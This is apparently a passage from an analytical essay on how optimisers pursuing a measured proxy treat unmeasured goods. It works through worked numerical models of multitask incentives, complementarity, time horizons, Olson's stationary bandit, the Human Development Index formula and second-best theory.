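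Some of the extra output may also have come from complementarity in production, because a mill that makes fewer faulty pieces needs fewer people to mend them. Other gains were unrelated to quality. Routine maintenance reduced machine downtime, and incentive pay improved attendance. The consultants changed many practices together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better quality from the other effects.

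The consultants set up systems to measure output, quality and inventory, and then helped managers improve all three. Tidier floors were also supposed to reduce accidents, but J-PAL gives no figures for accidents, so we don't know whether the workers became safer as the mills became more productive.

For *Do Management Interventions Last* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. The most common explanations included managers leaving and directors not having enough time. Waste evidently returns when people stop attending to it, so a factory may repeatedly have room to improve both goods without ever reaching its frontier.

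### When there is more to share

The frontier itself can also move outwards, as people acquire more resources or learn to do more with them. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Trade-off Models* describes a trade-off as a see-saw with, for example, low cost at one end and speed at the other. Nigel Slack, a professor at Warwick Business School, pointed out that instead of tipping the see-saw, one can raise the pivot, which lifts both ends.

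The engineer Eric Drexler made the most ambitious argument of this kind in a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2018). The talk is about rival parties, such as countries, rather than rival goods. Drexler expects artificial intelligence to expand productive capacity enormously, and asks how the prospect of a thousand times more resources would change the parties' reasons for fighting over them. He calls futures in which more or less everyone is much better off "Paretotopian".

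Suppose that A and B each start with half a unit of resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent and A takes 90 per cent of it, B drops from 0.5 to 0.15. If the total grows a thousandfold and A is just as greedy, B still ends up with 100 units. Drexler measures how much people benefit by the logarithm of their resources, so that each doubling counts the same:

gain = ln(resources afterwards ÷ resources before).

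| Growth in total | Gain to each from an equal split | A's gain from taking 90% | B's gain if A takes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

A grab for 90 per cent might fail. If failure leaves A where it started, then with 50 per cent growth the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 41 per cent. With thousandfold growth the chance must be above 92 per cent, because A risks a gain of 6.91 for another 0.59. If a failed grab means war, the chance must be higher still.

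On a logarithmic scale, the extra gain from greed is 0.59 in both rows, so growth only increases what A stands to lose. In a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler adds that growth would also make real people care less about the extra gain. Someone with $100,000 a year would be far keener to double it than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million. He stresses that the parties must face the whole expansion as a single decision. A thousandfold increase amounts to about seventeen successive increases of 50 per cent, and if the parties bargain separately over each one, they are back in the first row of the table, where greed is much easier to justify.

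It's tempting to read happiness and beauty for A and B, and conclude that a rich enough world will have plenty of both. But A held back because B could fight, and beauty can't. An optimiser that counts only happiness risks nothing by spending all the new resources on happiness. Suppose that the budget in the diagram doubles from 20 to 40:

| Policy | Budget of 20 | Budget of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Split the budget equally | 3.32 happiness, 3.32 beauty | 4.32 happiness, 4.32 beauty |
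| Maximise happiness | 4.25 happiness, 0 beauty | 5.29 happiness, 0 beauty |

Doubling the budget raises true utility under both policies, from 6.64 to 8.64 if the optimiser splits it and from 4.25 to 5.29 if it doesn't. Under the second policy, beauty doesn't increase, and the shortfall from the best feasible state grows from about 2.4 to about 3.4. Diminishing returns don't change which state the optimiser picks, because the state with the most happiness also has the highest logarithm of happiness.

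Two parts of Drexler's argument apply here. First, some people who care about beauty may have the power to make trouble, which would give the optimiser someone to bargain with. Second, Drexler notes that some wants can be fully satisfied. If the optimiser is content with 4.25 units of happiness, the larger budget leaves about 21 units of resources unspent, enough for 4.39 units of beauty if somebody else spends them on it.

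If the frontier keeps moving outward, both goods could, in principle, keep rising indefinitely. Shovelain expects the same path as before, up to the frontier and then along it, provided that the world approaches the frontier much faster than the frontier recedes. The essay applies this to competitiveness, meaning success in things like politics, war and profit-making, and to what humanity ultimately values. Both improve while technology keeps opening up new possibilities, but once it slows down or reaches its limit, competitiveness keeps rising while what humanity values declines. One reader pointed out that competition sometimes serves the common good, as it does in many markets. Shovelain agreed, adding that if the two aims are not wholly independent, competitiveness may peak with some of the common good still intact.

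Another reader doubted that we are ever at the frontier once we count every good, since two goods may be in conflict while a third has plenty of room to improve. That may well be right, but room to improve music lessons does little for history lessons. In the same economy, a faster optimiser would also reach the trade-offs sooner than a slower one. If the optimiser finds waste slowly, it may never catch up with a growing economy, and measured and unmeasured goods could rise together for generations.

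## When the unmeasured good helps to produce the measured one

If an unmeasured good helps to produce the measured one, even an optimiser that gives it no weight has a reason to keep some of it. For example, a bakery that counts only loaves still needs its bakers to be healthy enough to knead. This reason holds even when there is no waste left to remove and no growth to share. Economists have studied its strength mainly by looking at pay.

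Holmstrom and Milgrom began *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in speaking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that either side could be right, depending on whether doing more of one kind of teaching makes the other harder or easier.

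### A teacher with two tasks

In their model, a teacher chooses how much effort, t₁, to put into basic skills, which tests measure, and how much, t₂, to put into higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. Her cost function represents the burden of this effort, such as tiredness. Its *cross-term*, C₁₂, is how much a little more effort on one task changes the cost of a little more effort on the other. If an hour of spelling drills leaves her too tired to lead a discussion, C₁₂ is positive and the tasks are substitutes. If children who can spell are easier to hold a discussion with, C₁₂ is negative and the tasks are complements.

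Suppose the school pays a bonus of w for each unit of drilling. It pays nothing for discussion, but the teacher enjoys it and gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit. She maximises

w·t₁ + t₂ − ½t₁² − ½t₂² − c·t₁·t₂,

where c is the cross-term. The squared terms make each extra unit of a task more tiring than the last. At her best choice, a little more of either task costs exactly what it brings in, so t₁ + c·t₂ = w and t₂ + c·t₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives t₂ = (1 − cw) / (1 − c²).

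| Cross-term | Drilling, w = 1 | Discussion, w = 1 | Drilling, w = 2 | Discussion, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| c = 0 (independent) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c = −0.5 (complements) | 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

Doubling the bonus eliminates discussion in the first row and increases it by a third in the last. In the first row, two units of drilling raise the burden of even the first bit of discussion to 1 per unit, which equals the satisfaction she gets from it. In the last row, the extra drilling makes discussion easier, so she does more of it, although the school still pays nothing for it.

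Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out the bonus that a school should choose if it cares about both skills:

w = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of each task is worth to the school, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The denominator reduces the bonus if test scores are noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r). If the scores contain no noise, the formula for the example is w = B₁ − c·B₂. Suppose a unit of either task is worth 2 to the school. The school should then pay a bonus of 2 if the tasks are independent, 1 if they are substitutes and 3 if they are complements. In the last case the school pays more for basic skills than they are worth, because the bonus also increases discussion.

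With substitutes, the formula can even give a negative bonus. If c is 0.5 and discussion is worth more than twice as much as drilling, the school would have to pay for worse results. A teacher could easily produce those on purpose, so the sensible bonus is then zero, even if the tests are perfectly accurate.

### One pool of attention

Most of the article is about tasks that draw on a single pool of attention, so that only the total amount of work matters to the person doing it. In the example, this means that c is 1 and any bonus above 1 moves all the teacher's effort into drilling.

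Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor who renovates a house. He doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and within that limit he will divide his time as the homeowner asks. If she offers even a small bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed pays him more than an hour spent on courtesy or attention to detail, so he spends every hour on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without any care is worthless to her, so she does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They think this may be why contracts for home renovation seldom reward punctuality, while those for commercial buildings, whose quality is easier to specify, often do. Another explanation they mention is that homeowners keep changing the design.

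For tasks that compete in this way, they suggest splitting the jobs. One worker does the tasks that are easiest to measure, under strong incentives, and another does the rest. A school could pay one teacher by results to drill students and another a fixed wage to lead discussions. But their model of job design leaves out complementarities between tasks. If drilling a class makes it easier for the same teacher to lead its discussions, splitting the job loses that benefit.

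So the sign of the cross-term determines whether rewarding a measured task helps an unmeasured one. We can't tell the sign by thinking about the tasks in general, but experiments that reward one task and track the other can help estimate it.

### When the day is full

The mathematical name for complementarity of this kind is *supermodularity*. A function f is supermodular if, for any two lists of amounts x and y,

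f(x ∨ y) + f(x ∧ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y),

where x ∨ y takes the larger amount of each item and x ∧ y the smaller. For smooth functions, this means that more of one item never reduces what a little more of another adds. The standard book on the subject is *Supermodularity and complementarity* (Topkis, 1998), which traces many economic results in which one choice rises with another to this property. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used a method of this kind to explain why factories were moving from mass production to flexible equipment, higher quality and quicker responses to the market. The method doesn't require smooth functions or steadily diminishing returns, so it can handle choices that come in lumps, such as whether to buy a machine.

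The teacher's objective is supermodular when c is −0.5, so if she can choose any amount of each task, a higher bonus for drilling never reduces discussion. The result depends on her being able to choose the amounts freely, which a fixed budget prevents. Quah (2003), in *Comparative Statics with Concave and Supermodular Functions*, explains why the standard theorem doesn't cover budgets. The theorem requires that whenever two combinations are possible, the combination with the larger amount of each item is possible too. A teacher with six hours can spend five on drilling and one on discussion, or the reverse, but she can't spend five on each.

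Suppose the teacher's total effort can't exceed 6, and that the tasks are complements as before.

| Bonus w | Drilling | Discussion | Discussion if the tasks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.67 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Discussion peaks when the bonus is 2, because the two tasks then fill her day exactly. Extra drilling comes out of her free time up to that point and out of discussion after it. When the bonus reaches 6, discussion is back to where it was with no bonus, and at 10 she does none.

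The tasks are still complements in her costs. At a bonus of 10, the first hour of discussion would be worth about 4 to her after its cost, more than at any lower bonus in the table, because she has done so much drilling. But the sixth hour of drilling is also worth about 4, so she has no reason to replace it with discussion. A researcher who varied this teacher's bonus between 0 and 2 would correctly report that rewarding drills encourages discussion, and one who varied it between 4 and 10 would correctly report that it discourages discussion.

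Complementarity still helps preserve discussion. If the tasks were independent, discussion would disappear at a bonus of 7 instead of 10, and there would be less of it at every bonus below 10. But complementarity can't make discussion keep rising as the school increases the bonus for test scores.

A larger budget has a different effect from a larger bonus. Quah proves that a larger budget raises every good if the objective is supermodular and *concave*, which roughly means that each further step in any one direction adds less than the one before. The teacher's objective meets both conditions. With a bonus of 4, increasing her limit from 6 to 8 raises drilling from 4 to 5 and discussion from 2 to 3. In the happiness-and-beauty diagram, by contrast, the optimiser spent all of a doubled budget on happiness, because beauty did not help to produce happiness.

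### A bakery that counts only bread

The teacher enjoys discussion, so she isn't indifferent to the unmeasured good. The owner of a bakery might be. Suppose he has 12 units to spend each year. He spends h of them on his workers' health, for example on rest breaks and on ventilation that clears flour dust, and the other 12 − h on ovens, flour and so on. Output is

y = √h · (12 − h).

Spending on flour and spending on the bakers' health multiply each other's effect on output, because sick bakers waste flour and even healthy ones can't bake without it. The owner wants only to maximize output, y. True utility also counts the bakers' health for its own sake, at 2 per unit of health spending, h, so it is y + 2h.

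| Health spending | Output | True utility | Output gained per unit from a little more health spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 13 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 6 | 14.7 | 26.7 | −1.2 |
| 7.7 | 11.9 | 27.3 | −2 |
| 12 | 0 | 24 | −3.5 |

If the bakery starts with health spending of 1, the owner raises it to 4 because healthier bakers make more bread. Output and health both rise, and true utility goes from 13 to 24. If the bakery starts at 7.7, which is the best state, the owner pursues the same target by cutting health spending to 4, and true utility falls from 27.3 to 24. Someone who saw only one of these cases could wrongly conclude that pursuing output always helps workers or always harms them.

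The pessimistic argument fails here only when health spending is low. Theorem 1 of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* assumes that more of any good always takes resources. The bakery's constraint is C = y − √h·(12 − h) ≤ 0, where y is bread output and h is health spending. Below h = 4, spending a little more on health lowers C, because it increases the amount of bread the bakery can make. Above 4, it raises C, so the theorem's argument still applies. The owner cuts health spending to gain output, but he stops at 4 instead of going to zero.

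This also changes what follows from Neth's condition of Actual Balance, which holds when every state with the unmeasured good at its floor is worse than the current one. A bakery that spends 1 on health meets the condition, because it would produce nothing if it spent nothing on health. In the earlier model, meeting the condition would mean that maximising output lowers true utility, but here maximising output nearly doubles it. Neth's conclusion holds only if the optimiser drives the unmeasured good to its floor, which this owner has no reason to do.

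The direction of the help also matters. In this model health helps to produce bread, but bread does not improve health, so an owner who counted only health would spend all 12 units on it and bake nothing. True utility would again be 24, but only by coincidence.

The owner spends a third of any budget on health. If the budget doubled to 24, he would spend 8 on health, while the best amount would be about 12.8. The shortfall in true utility would grow from 3.3 to 4.4, but it would shrink from 12 to 7 per cent of the best attainable utility. Workers gain from the bakery's growth even though its owner is indifferent to them.

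### Why the last unit adds nothing

The owner's stopping point illustrates a general result. Once an optimiser has maximised its proxy, an extra unit of the unmeasured good adds nothing to the proxy, provided the amount of that good is between the lowest and highest possible. If adding or removing a little of the good would raise the proxy, the optimiser would already have done so.

People who value the good for itself would still gain from more of it. In the bakery, where output changes smoothly, raising health spending slightly past the level that maximizes output barely reduces output. If health spending rises from 4 to 4.5, output drops from 16 to 15.9, but true utility rises from 24 to 24.9. The owner has no reason to make that increase, so he always spends too little on health.

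Complementarity therefore sets a minimum for the unmeasured good, equal to the amount most useful for producing the measured one. This isn't the best amount, because it doesn't depend on how much people value the unmeasured good. If they valued health at 20 per unit instead of 2, the best choice would be to spend the whole budget on it, but the owner would still spend 4.

There is an exception if the two goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Suppose that every unit of flour and equipment needs one unit of health spending, so output is the smaller of h and 12 − h. Output then peaks at h = 6, and each further unit of health spending reduces it by one unit. If people value health at 0.5 per unit, 6 is also the best amount, and the owner chooses it even if he doesn't care about health. If they value it at 2 per unit, he still spends too little on health.

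When the peak is smooth, even a rough measure of the missing good is useful. Unlike in the happiness-and-beauty diagram, even a very small weight on that good raises true utility, because the owner gives up almost no output when he first responds to it. If his target includes health at 0.5 per unit, a quarter of its true worth, he raises health spending to 4.7 and true utility rises from 24 to 25.3. Including health at half its true worth raises true utility to 26.3, which removes about 70 per cent of the shortfall.

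The floor is lower when the measured good depends less on the unmeasured one. If the owner bought a machine to do the kneading, for example, health might matter less to baking. If output were then h^0.1·(12 − h) instead of h^0.5·(12 − h), the owner would spend only about 1.1 on health.

The need may also change for reasons that have little to do with health. Porter and Siggelkow (2008), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, argue that the way two of a firm's activities interact can depend on its other choices. A bakery that sells hand-shaped loaves may lose a lot when an experienced baker is off sick, whereas one that sells sliced bread from a production line may hardly notice. If the first bakery switches to sliced bread, the owner has less reason to look after his bakers, even though their health is the same as before. *The Whole Is More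 Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of the evidence on complementarities in organisations, recommends studying many elements of a firm together instead of a selected few. Evidence that health raised output in one firm is therefore a poor guide to how much health another firm will pay for.

### How far ahead the optimiser looks

The unmeasured good often takes time to improve the measured one. A bakery pays for physiotherapy this month and gets the extra bread over several years, so how much it will pay depends on how many of those years the person in charge counts.

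Suppose that spending h once on the bakers' backs adds √h to output every year afterwards. A manager who expects to stay for T years, and who values each year equally, chooses h to maximise T·√h − h, which gives h = T²/4. She spends 1 if she expects to stay for two years, 4 for four years and 9 for six years. The exact figures depend on the square root, but whenever the benefits come later than the costs, a manager with a longer horizon counts more of the instrumental benefit and so has more reason to spend, which raises the floor.

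*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) applies similar reasoning to rulers. "Roving bandits" steal what they can and move on, so nobody has a reason to invest or produce. A "stationary bandit" settles down as a dictator and steals through taxes. If he feels secure, he gains by keeping the peace and supplying other public goods, because more productive subjects pay more tax. His revenue is the measured good, and his subjects' prosperity is an unmeasured good that helps to produce it.

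A ruler who expects to fall soon behaves more like a roving bandit. According to Olson, he gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it will yield while he is in power. Suppose an olive grove is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last ten years will seize it, because he would collect only 50 in tax, while one who expects to last thirty would collect 150 and will leave it with its owner. Dourado infers in *An Olsonian puzzle* that, other things equal, autocrats who feel secure will set lower taxes than those who fear being deposed, and will be more likely to invest in public goods.

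But even a perfectly secure ruler won't cut taxes below the rate that brings him the most revenue. Suppose that his subjects produce 100 a year if he doesn't tax them, and that each percentage point of tax reduces this by 1. Revenue is highest at a tax rate of 50 per cent, when they produce 50 and each side gets 25. If he lowered the rate to 40 per cent, they would produce 60, of which he would get 24 and they would keep 36. However long he expects to rule, he won't do this, because he would lose 1 each year and he doesn't value the 11 that his subjects would gain.

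According to Dourado's summary, Olson also argued that a self-interested majority would tax less than a stationary bandit. One reason might be that its members earn money as well as spending tax revenue, so they count some of the private income that the bandit ignores. In the example, a ruling group that earned a quarter of the country's private income would choose a tax rate of about 33 per cent, even though it looks no further ahead than the bandit.

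The economist Tyler Cowen doubts the whole account in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006). He points out that much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and he offers Stalin and Mao, who both ruled for decades, as counterexamples. If a dictator mainly wants control, prosperous subjects may be of little use to him or even a threat, and a long reign then gives them no protection. Whether an unmeasured good is complementary depends on the target, so we can't infer from evidence that prosperity raises tax revenue how a ruler who wants something other than revenue will treat prosperity.

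Ownership can give a person a reason to protect future value that no one measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a worker who uses a machine. The firm can measure her output but not how she affects the machine's future value. If the firm owns the machine and pays her by output, she will neglect its upkeep, so the firm does better to pay a fixed wage. If she owns the machine, she bears the cost of wearing it out. She may even be too careful with it, in which case strong rewards for output can get her to work it harder.

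They see this pattern in fast food. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, so they kept at least 90 per cent, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit reward for sales or profit. Unlike a manager on commission, a franchisee owns the restaurant's future earnings and so has a reason to protect its reputation. The comparison fits the theory, but it covers only how the companies paid people, not whether the franchised restaurants were in better condition.

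An optimiser with a long horizon looks after an unmeasured good only for as long as that good helps to produce the measured one. If the bakers retire after six years, a manager who plans to stay for twenty still spends 9 on their backs, the same as one who plans to stay for six. The bakers may live for another thirty years, but the state of their backs in that time doesn't affect how much bread the bakery produces.

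## Why wanting two goods together does not protect the unmeasured one

The bakery owner spends money on his bakers' health because healthy bakers make more bread. Suppose that people also enjoy bread more when they are well. This gives him no further reason to spend, because his target is the number of loaves, not how much eating them is worth to anyone. This complementarity in preferences makes having both goods more valuable, so people lose more when an optimiser pursues one and gives up the other.

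### How easily one good replaces another

Suppose two goods, x and y, each cost 1 per unit, the budget is 10, and neither quantity can fall below zero. At the start there are 3 units of each good, and 4 of the budget is unspent. An optimiser that measures only x will spend the whole budget on x, ending with 10 units of x and none of y, however much people want the two goods together.

The value of that final state depends on how well more x makes up for the missing y. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If the price of one good rises by 1 per cent relative to the other's, people change the ratio in which they buy the two by about σ per cent. The elasticity is very high for two brands of flour and zero for left and right shoes, which people buy in pairs whatever each costs.

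A standard formula keeps the elasticity the same at every combination of goods:

U = (½x^ρ + ½y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

At an elasticity of 1 the formula becomes √(xy), and at zero it becomes the smaller of x and y. When x and y are equal, the formula always gives that same amount, so the start is worth 3 in every row of the table. The columns show the steps of an optimiser that spends the unused budget on x before it cuts y.

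| Elasticity | Start (3, 3) | Budget spent (7, 3) | Nearly at the maximum (9, 1) | Proxy's maximum (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.6 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With perfect substitutes, the optimiser does no harm by dropping y, and 5 is the highest achievable value. With an elasticity of 2, the world ends up slightly worse than it began. With an elasticity of 1 or less, ten units of x are worth nothing without any y. Below the break-even elasticity of about 2.4, this world meets Neth's condition of Actual Balance.

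The formula also shows why the damage speeds up. One more unit of y is worth (x/y)^(1/σ) units of x to people, which is 1 at the start. At (8, 2), it is 2 if the elasticity is 2, 4 if the elasticity is 1, and 16 if the elasticity is 0.5. Both goods still cost 1 per unit, so people would want to trade some x back for y. The optimiser keeps trading y for x because its target is the same in every row.

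Economists often call goods complements only if the elasticity is below 1. In this model, though, more x makes an extra unit of y more valuable in every row except the first, so the preferences in those rows are all complementary to some degree.

A larger budget may not help. If it rises from 10 to 1,000, the optimiser produces 1,000 units of x, which give a true utility of 250 at an elasticity of 2 but still zero at an elasticity of 1. In the latter case, a law reserving a single unit of y would do more good than the larger budget. Under that law, the original budget would produce 9 units of x and 1 of y, giving a true utility of 3.

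Customers' preferences sometimes give the optimiser a reason to supply both goods. A grocer who counts only bread sales will still stock butter if shoppers go elsewhere when there is none. Butter then helps to sell bread, the measured good, so the grocer is in the same position as the bakery owner. But if a government depot hands out bread rations and its manager is judged on loaves delivered, running out of butter does not reduce deliveries.

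### What illness does to the value of money

We can't tell from common sense alone whether health and consumption are complements of this kind, because bad knees make a walking holiday worth less to someone but a stairlift worth more. Economists have tried to find out which effect is larger.

In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo used a survey that interviews the same older Americans every two years. They focused on people who had health insurance and no longer worked, so that illness would have little effect on their earnings or medical bills. Their proxy for utility was whether people said they had been happy much of the time in the past week. They examined whether the happiness gap between people with high and low long-run incomes changed when both groups developed chronic diseases.

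For example, suppose that 90 per cent of richer people and 80 per cent of poorer people say they are happy when healthy, but only 50 and 42 per cent say so after a serious illness. The advantage of being richer has fallen from 10 percentage points to 8, which suggests that money adds a fifth less to happiness in illness.

They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of chronic diseases goes with a fall of 10 to 25 per cent in the *marginal utility of consumption*, the value of a little more spending, compared with having no chronic disease. On this estimate, if a government raised output in a way that made people ill, they would lose some of their health and also get less out of the extra output.

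The method's result depends on how one reads the happiness scale. In the invented example, the gap between the two groups shrinks in percentage points, but the ratio rises from 1.13 to 1.19, so someone who compares ratios would reach the opposite conclusion. The sign of Γ, the measure of complementarity between two goods, had the same weakness. The survey also covers only older people, and their long-run income is an imperfect guide to what they spend.

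Studying lottery winners avoids one difficulty, because their winnings don't come from careers or habits that may also affect their health. *Fit to consume* (2025) compared the effect of winnings on people in better and worse health, and found evidence that extra consumption is worth more to the healthy. In a simulation of lifetime saving, taking this effect into account lowered the best amount to save for retirement by only 1.4 per cent.

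Spending during illness points the same way. In *Why Does Consumption Fluctuate in Old Age*, Blundell, Borella and colleagues (2020) found that older people spend less after even a temporary decline in health, mostly because spending has become less valuable to them, and that richer households cut back on luxuries. In *Health-Dependent Preferences, Consumption, and Insurance*, Russo (2026) found that a model of American households could reproduce how far they insure themselves against ill health only if illness reduced the value of consumption.

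*Health and the Marginal Utility of Consumption*, a European study, reached the opposite result. It estimated how much extra income people need to feel as well off financially after their health declines. Extra money was worth roughly 28 per cent more to people who have trouble with everyday activities such as washing and dressing, and medical bills did not explain the difference. The studies may disagree because they use different measures of wellbeing, or because some illnesses create needs that money can meet while others make the things people used to buy less enjoyable.

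The evidence leans towards complementarity between health and consumption among older Americans, but neither the size nor the sign of the effect is settled everywhere. These estimates also describe people with ordinary illnesses, and a strong optimiser might push health much lower. At the lowest level of health, death, consumption is worth nothing to the person.

### Putting both goods in the index

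Wanting both goods together protects them if the optimiser's target includes that preference. If the optimiser in the first example maximised √(xy), it would choose (5, 5), the best state for anyone who values the goods that way. Slightly wrong weights would again do little harm, since maximising x^0.51 · y^0.49 leads to (5.1, 4.9).

The company buying hard drives faces a similar choice when it scores suppliers' offers, because giving separate points for capacity and speed ignores how the value of one depends on the other. Engel and Wellman simulated auctions for such goods and found that, in most circumstances, total gains were significantly larger when traders could express these dependencies.

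The best-known index to make such a change is the United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index, which scores each country from 0 to 1 on life expectancy, education and income per head. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, so a gain of 0.1 in one made up for a loss of 0.1 in another, however low the second already was. The 2010 edition replaced this with the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.63 under the old formula and 0.43 under the new one.

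Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated that under the index's new formula, an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe counted for as much as an extra $0.51 of annual income per person. A policy that raised annual incomes there by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by a year would therefore raise the index. In the richest countries, an extra year of life expectancy counted for as much as about $9,000. The value in the richest country was more than 17,000 times that in the poorest, although its income was 460 times as high.

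The figure for Zimbabwe arises because a given percentage rise in any one score raises the geometric mean by the same amount. The index counts life expectancy from a minimum of 20 years, and Zimbabwe's was 47, so one more year raised its score by 1/27, or 3.7 per cent. For income, the index uses the logarithm and counts from a minimum of $163. Zimbabwe's income was about $176, which gave it a score so close to zero that another 50 cents raised it by 3.7 per cent.

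The new formula gives priority to whichever good has the lowest score. This stops an optimiser from abandoning a good altogether, but it also gives the other goods a low implied value. In a very poor country the lowest score is income, so health counts for little. All but eight of the 169 countries in the index had a lower implied value of longevity than under an arithmetic mean.

The distortion is worst for small steps out of extreme poverty. If Zimbabwe's income had been $500, with the same life expectancy, a year of life would have counted for about $21. A government that maximised the index might therefore begin by trading years of life for pennies, but it would not continue to do so as income rose.

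Francisco Rodríguez, who helped to produce the 2010 edition, argued in the index's defence that such trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that even calculating them was "incorrect". Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez had himself criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. Rodríguez's defence is more plausible if people use the index only to compare countries. If a government uses the index as a target, the trade-offs determine what it will give up.

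Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, also found that the Human Development Index (HDI) valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposed an alternative. But *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* argues that the indices Ravallion preferred have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. It traces each fault to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index without them. Anyone who measures all the goods must therefore still decide how much each should count at every level of the others.

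### Liberty and equality at full strength

The trade-offs so far have come from limited resources. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that some trade-offs would remain however much we had. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he argued that some great goods, by their nature, cannot exist together in full. If so, the idea of a perfect world containing all of them is incoherent.

Liberty and equality are his best-known examples. Suppose liberty means freedom from interference and equality means equal wealth. A hundred neighbours have £1,000 each, and 99 of them each pay £10 to hear the other one sing. She now has £1,990 and they have £990 each. To keep everyone's wealth equal, somebody has to forbid the concert or take back the money. Robert Nozick made this argument in 1974 using a basketball player. It also works if everyone starts with £1 million.

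The conflict in the example is between guaranteeing equal wealth and letting people do things that make it unequal. The neighbours could still be completely free and completely equal if nobody wanted to pay for a concert. Berlin's claim also concerns the two goods at full strength, so a dictatorship that imprisons its critics and gives their land to the ruler's family could still greatly improve both.

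Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, denied that there was a conflict. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he argued that our values form a unity and that we have to interpret each in light of the others. On his account, liberty is not the freedom to do whatever one likes, so a law against murder limits what people can do without taking away any liberty they had a right to. A fair tax likewise doesn't violate the singer's liberty, because she was never entitled to the money it takes. Equality doesn't require identical wealth either, since people who choose to work or spend differently may fairly end up with different amounts.

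A follower of Berlin can reply that Dworkin has removed the conflict by redefining the words. The singer still has less money after the tax, and she may reasonably feel that she has lost something even if the tax is just. Dworkin would say that this is a loss but not a wrong, and that two values conflict only if someone is wronged.

In Dworkin's view, we can't say what liberty is without knowing what equality requires, so an official who counts government restrictions isn't measuring liberty in his sense. This makes his view less reassuring than it sounds for someone choosing a target, because the available measures of liberty and equality may conflict even if the two ideals fit together perfectly.

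More resources could even make some goods harder to combine. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, quotes the political theorist Robert Goodin's suggestion that liberty, equality and fraternity might be achievable together only under severe material scarcity. Goodin offers this as a possibility, without evidence.

### Repairing part of a target

When we can't have every good in full, getting as close to the ideal as possible can be a mistake. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956, in what they called the *general theory of second best*. In an ideal economy, the rate at which people are willing to exchange any two goods equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that if something prevents this equality for one pair of goods, it is generally no longer best to insist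 on it for the other pairs, even where it is possible.

Suppose a city should ideally charge drivers and bus passengers the full cost of their journeys, including congestion, but has no way to charge drivers for congestion. If it still charges bus passengers the full cost, some will switch to cars and make traffic worse. The city may do better with a lower bus fare, even though that fare would be too low if drivers also paid for congestion.

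Wiens applies the theorem to political ideals, in a model that multiplies freedom (f), equality (e) and security (s) to get the value of a society. He argues that if a society can't achieve the ideal balance between freedom and security, it should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between freedom and equality. His numerical example doesn't fully illustrate this, because both balances reduce to the same equation, f = 2e²s², so a society that can't achieve one cannot achieve the other.

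The same reasoning applies to trying to improve a proxy one good at a time. Suppose a canteen has a budget of 12, and apples, slices of bread and pats of butter cost 1 each. An apple is worth 1 to the diners. A slice of bread with a pat of butter is worth 3, but neither is worth anything alone.

| What the target counts | What the canteen buys | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 12 apples | 12 |
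| Apples, and bread at 1.5 a slice | 12 slices of bread | 0 |
| Apples, and buttered bread at 3 | 6 slices of bread, 6 pats of butter | 18 |

Someone notices that the target leaves out bread and adds it at half the value of a buttered slice. The target now includes more of what people care about, but lunch is much worse. Adding bread helps only if the target also reflects that people want bread and butter together.

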